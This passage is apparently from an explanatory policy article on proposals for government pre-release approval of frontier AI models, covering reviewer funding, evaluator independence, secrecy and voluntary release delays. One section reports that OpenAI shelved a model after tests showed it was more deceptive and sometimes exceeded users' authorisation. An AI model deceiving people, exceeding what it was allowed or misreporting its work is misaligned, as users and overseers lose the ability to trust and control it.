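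A regulator could require a developer to offer a model on the developer's own servers for several months before releasing the weights. Early users would reveal some faults while the developer could still correct them. Reviewers would have to test separately for what people might do with the model after removing its safeguards, since this early use would not reveal that.

### Who would do the reviewing?

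A review agency would need money, computing power and people who understand frontier models. A draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FDA collected more than four times that amount in device fees alone in fiscal year 2025, but it has thousands of submissions to review. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, at that scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

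An approval agency may find hiring harder than funding, because most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

Hatheway contrasts this with clinical trials under an FDA framework, but drug companies, like device makers, run those trials themselves. The FDA's independence comes from setting standards for evidence, inspecting the work and being able to refuse approval. An AI agency could similarly let developers run most tests on their own computers, as long as its staff could observe the tests, repeat a sample of them and add others the developer had not seen.

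A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request to a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials could then check much more for themselves, but they would also hold several companies' most valuable secrets, which spies would want to steal.

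Secrecy creates another difficulty. Publishing every cyber test could help attackers or let developers train their models on the answers. But under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that this arrangement has no outside validation, so independent experts can't catch errors. De Mooy proposes that officials publish annual figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it approves through a PMA.

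The federation proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. But the Defense Department would choose the centres, and it has disputes with developers. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic might doubt the neutrality of an assessor the department chose.

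The AI Now Institute accepts that user fees give the FDA enough money for reviews, but objects that the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews, which gives them leverage. Five AI companies could have more leverage than thousands of device makers. If the five funded a $100 million budget equally, the agency would lose $20 million if one stopped paying. Congress could reduce this leverage by setting the fees itself and guaranteeing to cover any shortfall.

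Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. If the regulator assigned evaluators, a developer could not reward a lenient one by hiring it again.

### Do voluntary delays make a law unnecessary?

Developers delayed or cancelled several releases in 2026 without a court order or a new law. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it releases to users.

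Supporters of approval can cite these decisions as proof that an approval requirement is workable. Developers tested their models before release, found problems, and held the models back. A regulator could require the same of every developer.

Opponents can use the same decisions to argue that the law is not needed. Trump has dismissed the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax" and prefers voluntary commitments. His former adviser David Sacks went further, calling outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. If Sacks is right, a law that relied on such assessments would be a mistake, but the public would also have less reason to trust a company's decision to release a model based on its own tests.

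Companies may also find it harder to stop releasing models in the future. Senator Adam Schiff argues that profit and competition make voluntary safeguards insufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Such commitments give a company a strong reason to keep releasing models.

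GPT-6.1 Astra was also a relatively easy case. Customers do not want a model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that made attacks on other people much easier. OpenAI's delay of Astra is better evidence of restraint in such a case, although the company released the model within weeks.

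The 2026 decisions are stronger evidence that a release gate can work than that companies will always impose one on themselves. Outsiders know about the releases that companies chose to stop, but they cannot count the models that companies released despite worrying results, because no law requires developers to submit all their results to a regulator.
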